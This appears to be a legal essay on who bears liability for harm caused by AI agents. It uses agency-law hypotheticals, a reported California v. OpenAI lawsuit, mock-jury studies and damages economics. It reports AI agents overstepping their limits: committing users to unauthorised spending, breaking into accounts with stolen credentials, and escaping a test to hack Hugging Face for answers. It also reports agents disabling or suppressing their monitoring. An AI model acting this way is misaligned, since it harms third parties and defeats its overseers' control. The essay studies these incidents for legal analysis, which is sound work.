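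Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to approach people but not to spend 24,000 francs, though the organisers could argue that he gave it apparent authority by letting it negotiate in his name. Yao would look first at whether the companies behind the agent had built in a spending limit or a request for confirmation.

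Liability for injuries caused by someone else's work depends mainly on control and scope. An employer controls how its employees work, so it is liable for wrongs they commit within the scope of their jobs. A client who controls only the result of an independent contractor's work usually isn't liable for harm caused by the contractor's methods. The scope of a job can include acts the employer has forbidden. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), an English court upheld a verdict against a bus company whose driver had blocked a rival's bus, although the company had told its drivers in writing not to do so.

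These tests assume that the worker is a person who can commit a wrong, which software can't do. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be an agent. Courts can avoid the problem by treating what the software did as the company's own act, much as Rivers did. That is easy when carelessness is enough for liability but harder when the law requires intent, because perhaps nobody at the company intended what the software did.

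The scope test also depends partly on whether the employee meant to serve the employer. Yao instead asks whether a chain of ordinary steps connects the user's goal to the harmful act, which a court could answer from the agent's logs. The rule on contractors is harder to adapt, because the victim can't sue a program instead of the client. A court would have to treat the company behind the program as the contractor, roughly as Lin did with Workday.

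An AI agent may also seem to have two principals, the user who gives it a task and the company that runs it. Courts have faced this problem with borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The hirer told the driver what to lift, but the authority was still liable for the driver's carelessness because the hirer could not control how he worked the crane. Most users of AI agents are in the hirer's position, because they choose the task while the company decides which tools the agent has and when it must stop and ask.

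### A flight paid for with someone else's points

Suppose a company runs an AI agent as a service, and a user tells the agent to book a flight to Toronto for under $500. No fare is that low. While searching, the agent finds another customer's password in a leaked file, logs in to that customer's airline account and uses their points to cover part of the fare.

The software probably had no authority from the user to do this. An instruction to book a flight includes permission to compare fares and enter the user's own card details. No reasonable person would take it to include breaking into another customer's account, which the user had no right to permit. Nor was there apparent authority, because the airline thought it was dealing with the other customer. But a user who learns what happened and keeps the ticket can become responsible for the break-in. A principal can ratify an unauthorised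 act by knowingly accepting its benefit. Even a user who knew nothing may have to pay back the value of the points.

If a travel agency's employee had committed the break-in to complete a booking, a court could well find that the employee was acting within the scope of the job, though by forbidden means, which would favor holding the company liable. Yao's test similarly suggests that the break-in was within scope, since a clear chain of steps connects it to the user's request. Under the reasoning in the crane case, the company would be the principal because it controlled how the agent worked. But the theory still requires an employee who committed a wrong, and there isn't one here.

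The hacking statute might not help either. If a court extended Smith's reasoning to this case, it would find that the user, not the company, accessed the airline's computers. But the statute covers only intentional access, and the user did not know that the agent would enter someone else's account, so neither the user nor the company would have broken the law. Lin saw the same kind of gap in her example of the secretly biased hiring tool. A judge could close the gap here by finding that this company had more control over its agent than Perplexity had over its own, which Smith's opinion allows.

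Negligent supervision is more promising, because it concerns the company's own fault. An employer can be liable for failing to supervise a worker it knew, or should have known, was dangerous. Hilbert makes a similar comparison with parents, who have a duty to supervise a child's online conduct once they know it is harmful. But many American courts also require proof that the worker committed a wrong, so ordinary negligence in designing and running the agent would be a better claim for the other customer. The company could have limited the agent to accounts the user had linked, or made it ask before using any new password. The company would struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, since Hilbert reports that an agent in a cybersecurity evaluation has already used stolen credentials to get into another company's systems. In California, a statute would also prevent the company from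 relying on the agent's autonomy alone as a defence.

Small changes in the facts would shift the blame:

| What changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The agent explained its plan and the user approved it | The user authorised the break-in and is directly liable, while the company may still be at fault for allowing it |
| The user turned off all confirmations after a clear warning | The user bears more of the blame, but the company isn't excused |
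| The company had ignored reports of similar break-ins | The negligence claim against the company becomes much stronger |
| The agent abandoned the booking and began selling stolen points | The user's instruction no longer explains the act, so the case against the user weakens |

The negligence claim could still fail because the other customer lost only points, and American law often denies compensation for purely financial loss. That limit would largely not apply if an agent used a stolen password to enter a hospital's system and changed a patient's prescription. If the change injured the patient, the patient could sue the company for carelessness that helped cause the injury, without proving that the agent was anyone's employee.

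## Agents with no user and California v. OpenAI

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian man who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full and told an AI agent to get him one. The agent allegedly broke into the reservation software and took the place away from somebody else. Somebody outside the AI company had set that agent's goal, but nobody outside OpenAI set the goal in July 2026, when hundreds of its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Some of the rules from earlier disputes clearly make OpenAI the actor and others barely apply, but California has chosen claims that mostly don't depend on those rules.

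### The break-in

OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of experimental models, and the agents were supposed to stay inside its research environment. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a report of 26 August that the agents had reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said its investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

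OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and chose their task, and the victim was an outside company. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But the facts resemble the escaped computer worm scenario that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined in 2024, and no court has yet ruled on similar facts.

### What California alleges

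The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. California makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. No court has made findings.

California's main allegation is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but, according to the state, deliberately leaves them off while experimenting. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The difference could matter at trial, because ignoring the signs would mean OpenAI knew of the danger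 and carried on, whereas missing them would mean its monitoring failed. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a related allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. It isn't clear what all of these incidents were or how serious they were. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some that the complaint describes, including incidents at the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In another, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys.

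California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second claim is partly about OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models securely, which California calls misleading. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on those assurances, only that they were likely to deceive the public.

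California wants orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If the judge counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face, the total would be about $88 million. Counting misleading statements could raise it further. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for the many misleading communications it had sent out to market pelvic mesh. Even so, an order about how OpenAI may test its models would probably matter more to the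 company than a fine.

OpenAI replied that California seems to be singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. In a statement reproduced in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. California disputes the claim of cooperation, alleging that OpenAI answered a subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI had apparently not filed a formal answer in court by early December.

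### Why a state would choose public nuisance

A public nuisance interferes with rights that the whole community shares. The classic examples are blocking a highway and polluting a river. No traveller owns the highway, so a public official sues and asks the court to order the defendant to clear it, a remedy called abatement. In California, the interference must be substantial and must affect a community or a considerable number of people at the same time.

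Attribution matters less in such a suit because California courts ask whether the defendant created or helped create the nuisance. In 2017, a state appeals court held three companies liable for having promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. Other people owned and painted the houses. The companies later settled for $305 million. If promoting paint was enough, a company that ran the agents itself can hardly argue that its role was too small. The ruling depended on the paint companies' knowledge of the danger, which may be why California stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

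A product claim would be awkward because OpenAI had not sold or released these experimental models. Florida's suit, by contrast, is about a chatbot that millions of people use. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* explains that the suit, which has ten counts by PPC Land's tally, treats ChatGPT as both a defective product and a public nuisance.

Negligence fits the facts better, but it mainly compensates people for past harm, and Hugging Face suffered this harm, not the state. Much of the harm may also be purely financial. In 2019, California's supreme court refused to let businesses sue in negligence for income they lost because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Nuisance lets the state act on a danger before it causes a disaster. Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters that AI agents could hack into the power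 grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The state also argues that organisations should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

OpenAI has at least two good arguments against the nuisance claim. Hacking a company violates that company's rights, and access to five customer datasets is not obviously an injury to the community. California's answer depends on the other incidents and on its argument that the next one could affect almost anything connected to the internet. A judge may worry that such a broad definition of nuisance would cover most risky businesses, much as Oklahoma's highest court worried in its opioid case.

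OpenAI could also argue that little is left to abate. It says it is isolating its testing environments better, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state points to an October disclosure that OpenAI had found agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If California can prove that such problems continue, the judge will have more reason to order changes.

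### The earlier rules without a user

In the copyright cases on volitional conduct, the actor is often whoever gave the last specific instruction. Somebody at OpenAI presumably started the evaluation, and a company is liable for what its employees do at work. But the instruction was presumably to complete a test, and there is no sign that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the rule doesn't identify an actor. The rule is even harder to apply when agents communicate with each other. California alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and that about 700 went on to attack. An agent that joined in after reading the board may have received its last specific instruction from another agent, which can't be sued.

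In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the appeals court treated a shopping assistant as its user's tool, so the user was the one who had accessed Amazon's computers. That reasoning points more clearly to OpenAI in California v. OpenAI, because nobody else was using the tool.

This could help an earlier suit over the same break-in. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in September under California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone or something else to do so. It also cites California's ban on pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence, in force since January 2026. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Removing that defence does not prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, and OpenAI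 says it didn't find out for days. LASST's own computers were also not attacked, so the court may have to decide whether LASST can sue before it considers who did the hacking.

Under *GEMA*, the Munich case on song lyrics, the actor is whoever built and runs the system. That rule fits the break-in almost perfectly, because one organisation trained the models, set the test and ran the agents. The only doubt is which part of OpenAI acted. California refers to the foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", but they are separate legal persons. If only the company ran the tests, the foundation could argue that controlling another organisation does not make it responsible for everything that organisation does. Identifying the actor also would not show that the act was wrongful. Copyright owners don't have to prove carelessness, but someone suing for negligence does, and the computer crime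 law requires knowledge.

The warnings that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would not help it against Hugging Face, which was not reading ChatGPT's output and had not agreed to accept any risk. Warnings may even hurt OpenAI, because California cites the company's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the attack was foreseeable. On the claim about misleading assurances, OpenAI might still argue that a reasonable reader who had seen its warnings would not take a general statement about secure testing as a guarantee that nothing would escape. That argument would be weaker for a specific promise, such as continuous monitoring.

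Besides the lack of a sale, a product claim would face the problem of identifying a safer design. One obvious candidate is the same model with the safeguards that OpenAI uses in public, but OpenAI could fairly reply that it learns little about a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. Better containment and closer monitoring are more convincing alternatives, but those are precautions in running a test, so the dispute would again be about whether OpenAI took enough care.

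LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This sounds like agency law, though software can't be a legal agent. If a court compared the agents to employees anyway, OpenAI could well be liable, just as an employer could be when an employee who is told to pass a test steals the answers, because the employee did the assigned job, though by forbidden means. But the comparison adds little, since treating the agents as OpenAI's instrument attributes their conduct to the company more directly.

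### Foreseeability and care

At the press conference, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," as quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), although OpenAI's press statement did not claim that somebody else had carried out the attack. The complaint is less consistent about who was responsible. It describes agents that "launched a cyberattack" and, in the next sentence, refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". California does not need to be precise about this because its complaint is about the testing and the assurances, both of which were clearly OpenAI's.

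The harder dispute is over what OpenAI should have expected. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It surely was, if the attack is described generally as hacking agents escaping from a badly monitored test. OpenAI may prefer to describe it more narrowly, as hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on an outside company to find the answers to a test. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours California.

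The earlier incidents would be better evidence, but only if OpenAI knew about them in time. California says OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after July. OpenAI couldn't have learned in July from an incident it discovered in September, though a judge could ask whether proper monitoring would have found it sooner.

OpenAI's remark about "every major AI lab" affects both questions. If all the leading developers have the same problem, OpenAI may have been as careful as its competitors. But a problem the whole industry has identified is also foreseeable. And in an ordinary negligence case, following industry practice is evidence of care but doesn't prove it. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable for not having working radios on its tugs, even though most tugboat owners didn't supply them.

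Four days before California sued OpenAI, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. In that suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly submitted to the Philadelphia police. California argues that developers can build AI safely with enough controls and that OpenAI failed to use them, whereas the nonprofits argue that no reliable method of control exists and that the companies must be stopped.

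If the nonprofits are right about the technology, OpenAI could argue that no amount of care would have prevented the escape, so holding it liable would amount to strict liability, which was the Georgia judge's objection in *Walters*. California could reply that OpenAI could have delayed the test or not run it. That reply is much more persuasive here than it was against ChatGPT's invented sentences, because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and nobody outside OpenAI was using these agents. But testing also benefits the public, since a developer that never tests for hacking ability won't know how well a model can hack before releasing it.

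The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Strict liability might still seem to suit a test that lets dangerous agents escape, as it does an escaped tiger. Courts are usually reluctant to apply it to products already sold, but that would not matter here.

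They may not need to explain exactly what happened inside the model. In an example from Anat Lior, another law professor, a court could infer fault from the mere fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. A judge could reason the same way about agents that leave a closed test and attack a stranger. The traditional version of this inference applies only to accidents that don't normally happen unless someone was careless, and nobody yet knows how often a careful developer's agents escape. Over 80 losses of control could mean that OpenAI was unusually careless or that escapes are common even when developers take care. The other companies' records would help to show which.

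### What a ruling would establish

A judge would probably decide this case without a jury, because California wants penalties and court orders instead of damages. That makes it more likely to produce written reasons that other courts can read, unlike a bare jury verdict. Only an appeal could produce a binding precedent, which would cover every trial court in California. Its value would depend on why one side won:

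| Outcome | What later courts could take from it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge refuses to dismiss the nuisance claim | Unsafe internal testing can in principle be a public nuisance | Whether OpenAI did what California alleges |
| OpenAI wins because the attack affected no public right | Nuisance law does not cover this kind of accident | Who acted, and whether a victim could sue for negligence |
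| OpenAI wins because the attack was unforeseeable | A developer may escape liability for the first accident of its kind | Later accidents, which this one has made foreseeable |
| OpenAI wins because it took reasonable care | An example of enough care in 2026 | How much care more capable models need |
| California wins only on misleading assurances | Developers must keep the safety promises they publish | How safe a test has to be |
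| California wins on nuisance after a trial | A developer can answer for its own agents without a user, a sale or a contract | What an injured person could recover |

A win for California on misleading assurances alone could perversely encourage developers to promise less, since that is the easiest way to comply unless a statute requires them to make such promises.

A win on the nuisance claim would help other states most. Axios reports that more than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in. Private victims would gain less, because in California a person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in a special way, and the Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages. After a much larger accident, victims would still need another claim and a developer with enough money to pay it.

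People harmed by the agents could still benefit from the court's findings of fact. If the court found after a trial that OpenAI had run the July test carelessly, a later judge might not let OpenAI deny it in a victim's lawsuit. This would apply only to OpenAI and this test. If California lost, victims would probably still be free to try to prove carelessness themselves, because they would not have had a chance to present their own evidence.

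The case could also settle. OpenAI would then probably agree to rules for its tests, perhaps in an enforceable court order. Such an order would set no precedent on who acted or how much care the law requires, but other attorneys general could ask the next developer to accept the same terms.

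## What these rulings would mean after a catastrophe

No court has yet ruled on an AI catastrophe, so lawyers in the first such case would have to argue from rulings on lyrics, refunds and chatbots. The table lists the main ones. It also includes *Cox v. Sony*, a broadband case, because AI companies will rely on it in copyright cases.

| Case | Court and stage | Other courts bound | Who acted | Decided or assumed? |
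|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | Canadian small-claims tribunal, final decision | None | Air Canada | Decided |
| Ultraman, Guangzhou (2024) | Chinese trial court, judgment | None | The website's operator | Decided |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou (2024) | Chinese trial court, upheld on appeal | None formally | Users, with the platform liable for helping | Decided |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) | US federal trial court, refusal to dismiss | None | Possibly Workday, as the employers' legal agent | Left open |
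| *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | Georgia trial court, summary judgment | None | OpenAI | Assumed |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | US federal trial court, refusal to dismiss, then settlement | None | No finding | Left open |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025) | German regional court, under appeal | None | OpenAI | Decided |
| Google's AI Overviews (2026) | German regional court, not final | None | Google | Decided |
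| *Cox v. Sony* (2026) | US Supreme Court, final | All US courts, on copyright | Cox's subscribers | Assumed |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (2026) | Delaware trial court, refusal to dismiss | None | Google | Assumed |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | US federal appeals court, early order overturned | Federal trial courts in the western states, on one hacking statute | The user | Decided on the evidence so far |
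| *California v. OpenAI* (2026) | California trial court, no ruling yet | None | No finding | Not yet considered |

### How little is fixed

Judges decided who acted in six of these cases. In four, all outside the United States, they found that the company had acted. The only American court to decide this found that the user had acted, in a dispute about online shopping. Its ruling is also the only AI ruling in the table that formally binds any other court. None of the six cases involved a physical injury.

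The American trial judges mostly did not need to resolve the matter. In *Mobley* and *Garcia* they decided only that the claims could go ahead, and *Garcia* then settled. OpenAI won *Walters*, but on grounds that would have applied to any publisher of the false statement. Judges are likely to keep avoiding the matter often, because they have no reason to take on a hard question when an easier one ends the case.

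Even a catastrophe might not lead courts to resolve these questions. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the American research institute RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) expect that a developer or its insurer will often have a strong financial reason to settle before a verdict. They also warn that the claims could bankrupt the developer. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against an American company, and the dispute would then shift from who acted to how the victims should share the remaining assets.

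### Are courts converging on the companies?

Hilbert sees much more agreement, arguing that American courts are "converging on a practical conclusion" that AI companies bear meaningful responsibility for what their systems do, even though the courts reach it through different areas of law. Hilbert bases this on *Anderson v. TikTok*, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, *Mobley* and *Garcia*.

Hilbert also gives a reason why courts should converge. Every machine learning system starts from a goal that a person chose, and people then make further choices about training, deployment, prompts and supervision after release. Hilbert compares the result to dice. Someone who makes a die that always lands on the same face knows what will come up, while someone who makes a fair die chooses only the odds. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer didn't choose the words a particular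 user gets but did choose the process that sets the odds, and Hilbert would hold the developer responsible for the kinds of harm those odds made foreseeable.

That is a decent argument about what courts should do, but it overstates what they have done. *Anderson* and *K.G.M.* are about social media feeds. *K.G.M.* is the only one of the four cases to reach a verdict, and both companies have appealed. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* and *Garcia* have won only permission to continue. The list also leaves out the cases that companies won, including *Walters*, *Cox* and the Perplexity appeal, all of which came before Hilbert's article. The German and Canadian rulings would support the thesis better, but Hilbert's claim is about American courts.

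No court in the table has accepted that nobody is responsible because the software acted on its own, so a company that blames its model will probably lose. It might still succeed by blaming the user. Hilbert's own framework shifts responsibility towards a user who gets around reasonable safeguards, although the company stays liable if the safeguards were inadequate. So even if Hilbert is right about the trend, that doesn't settle whether a company is liable when the user is a criminal.

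### An attack on thousands of strangers

van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful model without properly checking how people might misuse it. A bad actor uses the model to build a computer worm that they could not have built without it. Now suppose the worm shuts down hospitals and injures 6,000 patients. The police catch the attacker, who has no money. None of the patients has ever used the model, and they sue the developer for negligence.

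The developer's lawyers would have several rulings to cite. In the Perplexity appeal, the judges treated an AI agent as its user's tool. In *Cox*, the Supreme Court refused to hold a company liable merely for knowing that some customers were breaking the law. The judge in *Walters* refused to treat releasing an imperfect model as careless in itself. And New York's highest court held in November 2026 that the Buffalo gunman's acts broke the chain of causation between social media companies and the victims. Together, these rulings suggest that the attack was the attacker's own act and that the developer merely supplied a tool.

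The patients would reply that they are accusing the developer of carelessly releasing a dangerous model, not of launching the worm. The developer certainly did release the model, so most of the rulings about who copied, published or accessed something wouldn't help it. The Buffalo ruling could still help because it was about causation in an injury case, but it binds only New York's courts, and the majority tied it to unusual facts.

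It helps the patients that their injuries are physical, because the general duty of care covers physical injury. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey stress that this duty applies to AI developers even if no legislature ever mentions them. No such general duty protected Walters's reputation or the music publishers' royalties. But courts sometimes make exceptions to the duty for ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan, writing alone, cites rulings that a car dealer has no duty to check whether customers have a driving licence, even though some of them will foreseeably drive badly. The developer would argue that it is in the same position as the dealer. The patients would reply that a developer can train a model to refuse to write worms, whereas a dealer can't modify a car so that it won't run people over.

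The patients' lack of a contract with the developer also helps their case. They agreed to no terms of service and saw no warnings, so the reasoning in *Walters* about a sceptical reader does not apply to them. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, American courts have not required a contract for this kind of claim. The developer's best response is the old objection that, without a contract requirement, there is no obvious limit on who can sue.

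The arguments on foreseeability are more evenly balanced. Courts usually ask whether a third party's misuse was reasonably foreseeable, but Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn that in practice some require it to be especially foreseeable. AI companies constantly discuss misuse and spend money on preventing it, so they would find it hard to claim surprise. But an unprecedented kind of attack is easier to call unforeseeable. Abungu (2026), in the *Journal of Tort Law*, proposes that judges decide whether a duty exists using broad categories that favour plaintiffs, and leave the detailed facts for the later questions of breach and proximate cause. Under that approach the patients would probably establish a duty, but the developer could still win on causation.

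A large number of victims could help either the plaintiffs or the company. A reasonable company takes more care when the possible harm is larger, so a precaution that would be excessive for protecting song lyrics may be essential for protecting hospital systems. But judges have sometimes limited liability because the total damages would have been enormous. The victims would probably also live in many states, and which state's law applies depends partly on where the harm occurred. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey would not be surprised if states disagreed about AI misuse, as they do about guns.

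The patients must also prove that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused their injuries, a requirement that has little to do with those rulings. If the developer's failure was a lack of testing, they must show that testing would have changed the outcome, for example by leading the developer to add a safeguard that would have stopped this attacker. If the developer published the model's weights for anyone to download, the patients might struggle to prove that the attacker used this model, because the developer would have no logs of the attacker's use.

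Courts have good reasons to distinguish the small cases from this one, the best being that this one involves physical injury. The patients could still lose, but older doctrines about third-party crime are a more likely reason than anything judges have said in cases about lyrics or refunds.

### How jurors might divide the blame

If the patients' case went to trial, a jury would have to divide the fault between the developer and the attacker. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four scenarios: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a company's data. Nobody in the scenarios meant to cause the harm in question.

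Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and divided the fault again without it. In a third round, the researchers explained some of the rules that turn percentages into money, and a calculator showed what each answer would cost.

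In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one scenario. The researchers wanted to know where that blame went once the AI was no longer an option. Three participants who gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript show the range:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | Not allowed |
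| Another, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | Not allowed |
| The last, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |

The participant who ended at 55% for the deployer held the company responsible for its software. The one who ended at 47% scaled up everyone's share, and the one who ended at 30% blamed the company less than before. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user. Some blame leaked in 71 of the 97 responses (73%) that had blamed the AI. Much of this came from scaling up everyone's share, but in 27% of responses the victim or the user took on more blame than scaling would explain.

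The calculator made little difference. Participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross a threshold at which someone would owe everything or recover nothing. Those who did justified the change with a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the rule or the money.

These are individual answers to short descriptions, not verdicts from juries that have heard weeks of evidence, and the study treats developer and deployer as one party. A deliberate attacker would surely be blamed far more than the careless users in these scenarios. Still, the results should worry the 6,000 patients. Little blame could shift to them because they did nothing wrong, but it would shift to the attacker, who can't pay.

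How much that matters depends on the state. Suppose the patients lose $5 billion, and the jury puts 80% of the fault on the attacker and 20% on the developer. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the patients get $1 billion from the developer. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, they can get all $5 billion from the developer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying that rule to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect victims from blame leakage, though a developer could fairly object to paying all the damages when it was only 1% at fault. The choice between the two rules makes a $4 billion difference to these patients, and it doesn't depend on any of the AI rulings.

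### What the developer can lose

A developer can't pay more than it has, however a court divides the fault. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion × 0.001, or $50 million a year. If the developer could pay at most $10 billion, its expected loss is only $10 million a year. If there is also only a 40% chance that a court would hold it responsible, the developer's expected loss falls to $4 million a year.

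Spending $20 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Uncertainty about who is responsible accounts for only $6 million of the $46 million gap between $50 million and $4 million. The other $40 million is harm that the developer could never pay for, even under perfect attribution rules.

Attribution matters much more when a developer can afford to pay for the disaster. If the harm were $5 billion, the expected loss would be $5 million a year, but a developer with a 40% chance of being held responsible would expect to pay only $2 million of it. The whole $3 million gap would come from doubt about who is responsible. A bad attribution rule would therefore damage incentives most for catastrophes that are large but still within the developer's ability to pay.

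Executives also care about avoiding prison, their reputations and other people's lives, which this calculation leaves out. But a company already facing ruin may become more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that after causing a huge disaster, a developer could be tempted to race ahead while the lawsuits continue, hoping to earn enough to survive, because another disaster would cost it little extra.

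Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability does, because a careful company has some chance of not paying at all. One of the article's examples is a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes. The table adds up the costs in millions of dollars, assuming that the developer is always liable:

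| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total | Expected harm to everyone | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 200 | 400 |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one because it would cost the developer the least in total, at $60 million. If the law instead required only reasonable care, and courts accepted the advanced programme as enough, the developer would switch to that programme because it would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a disaster.

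But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one, because it would not spend $200 million when carelessness costs it $60 million in all. Negligence improves on strict liability here only when the required care is cheap compared with what the company can lose. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under either rule and concludes that regulators need to oversee developers before harm occurs. In 2024 Ramakrishnan had argued in the Wall Street Journal that such regulation might be premature and that tort law should be used instead, but now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

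### Paying for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making the company pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that it was running a much larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

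Weil's scheme depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. In the $50 billion example, the developer could not pay $40 billion of the harm. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, an extra $40 million in damages for each near miss would cover that amount. With ten near misses, the extra award would have to be $4 billion each time, and with two it would have to be $20 billion, which is more than the company has. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if near misses are too rare. It could also fail if companies find cheap ways to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

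American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs usually couldn't prove. State courts or legislatures could relax that requirement, but they couldn't remove the constitutional limit on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) gives Weil some support. The court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did.

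If the jury had picked 0.02% instead of 0.2%, each participant would get $2 million rather than $20 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could show which figure was right. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of this kind, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed.

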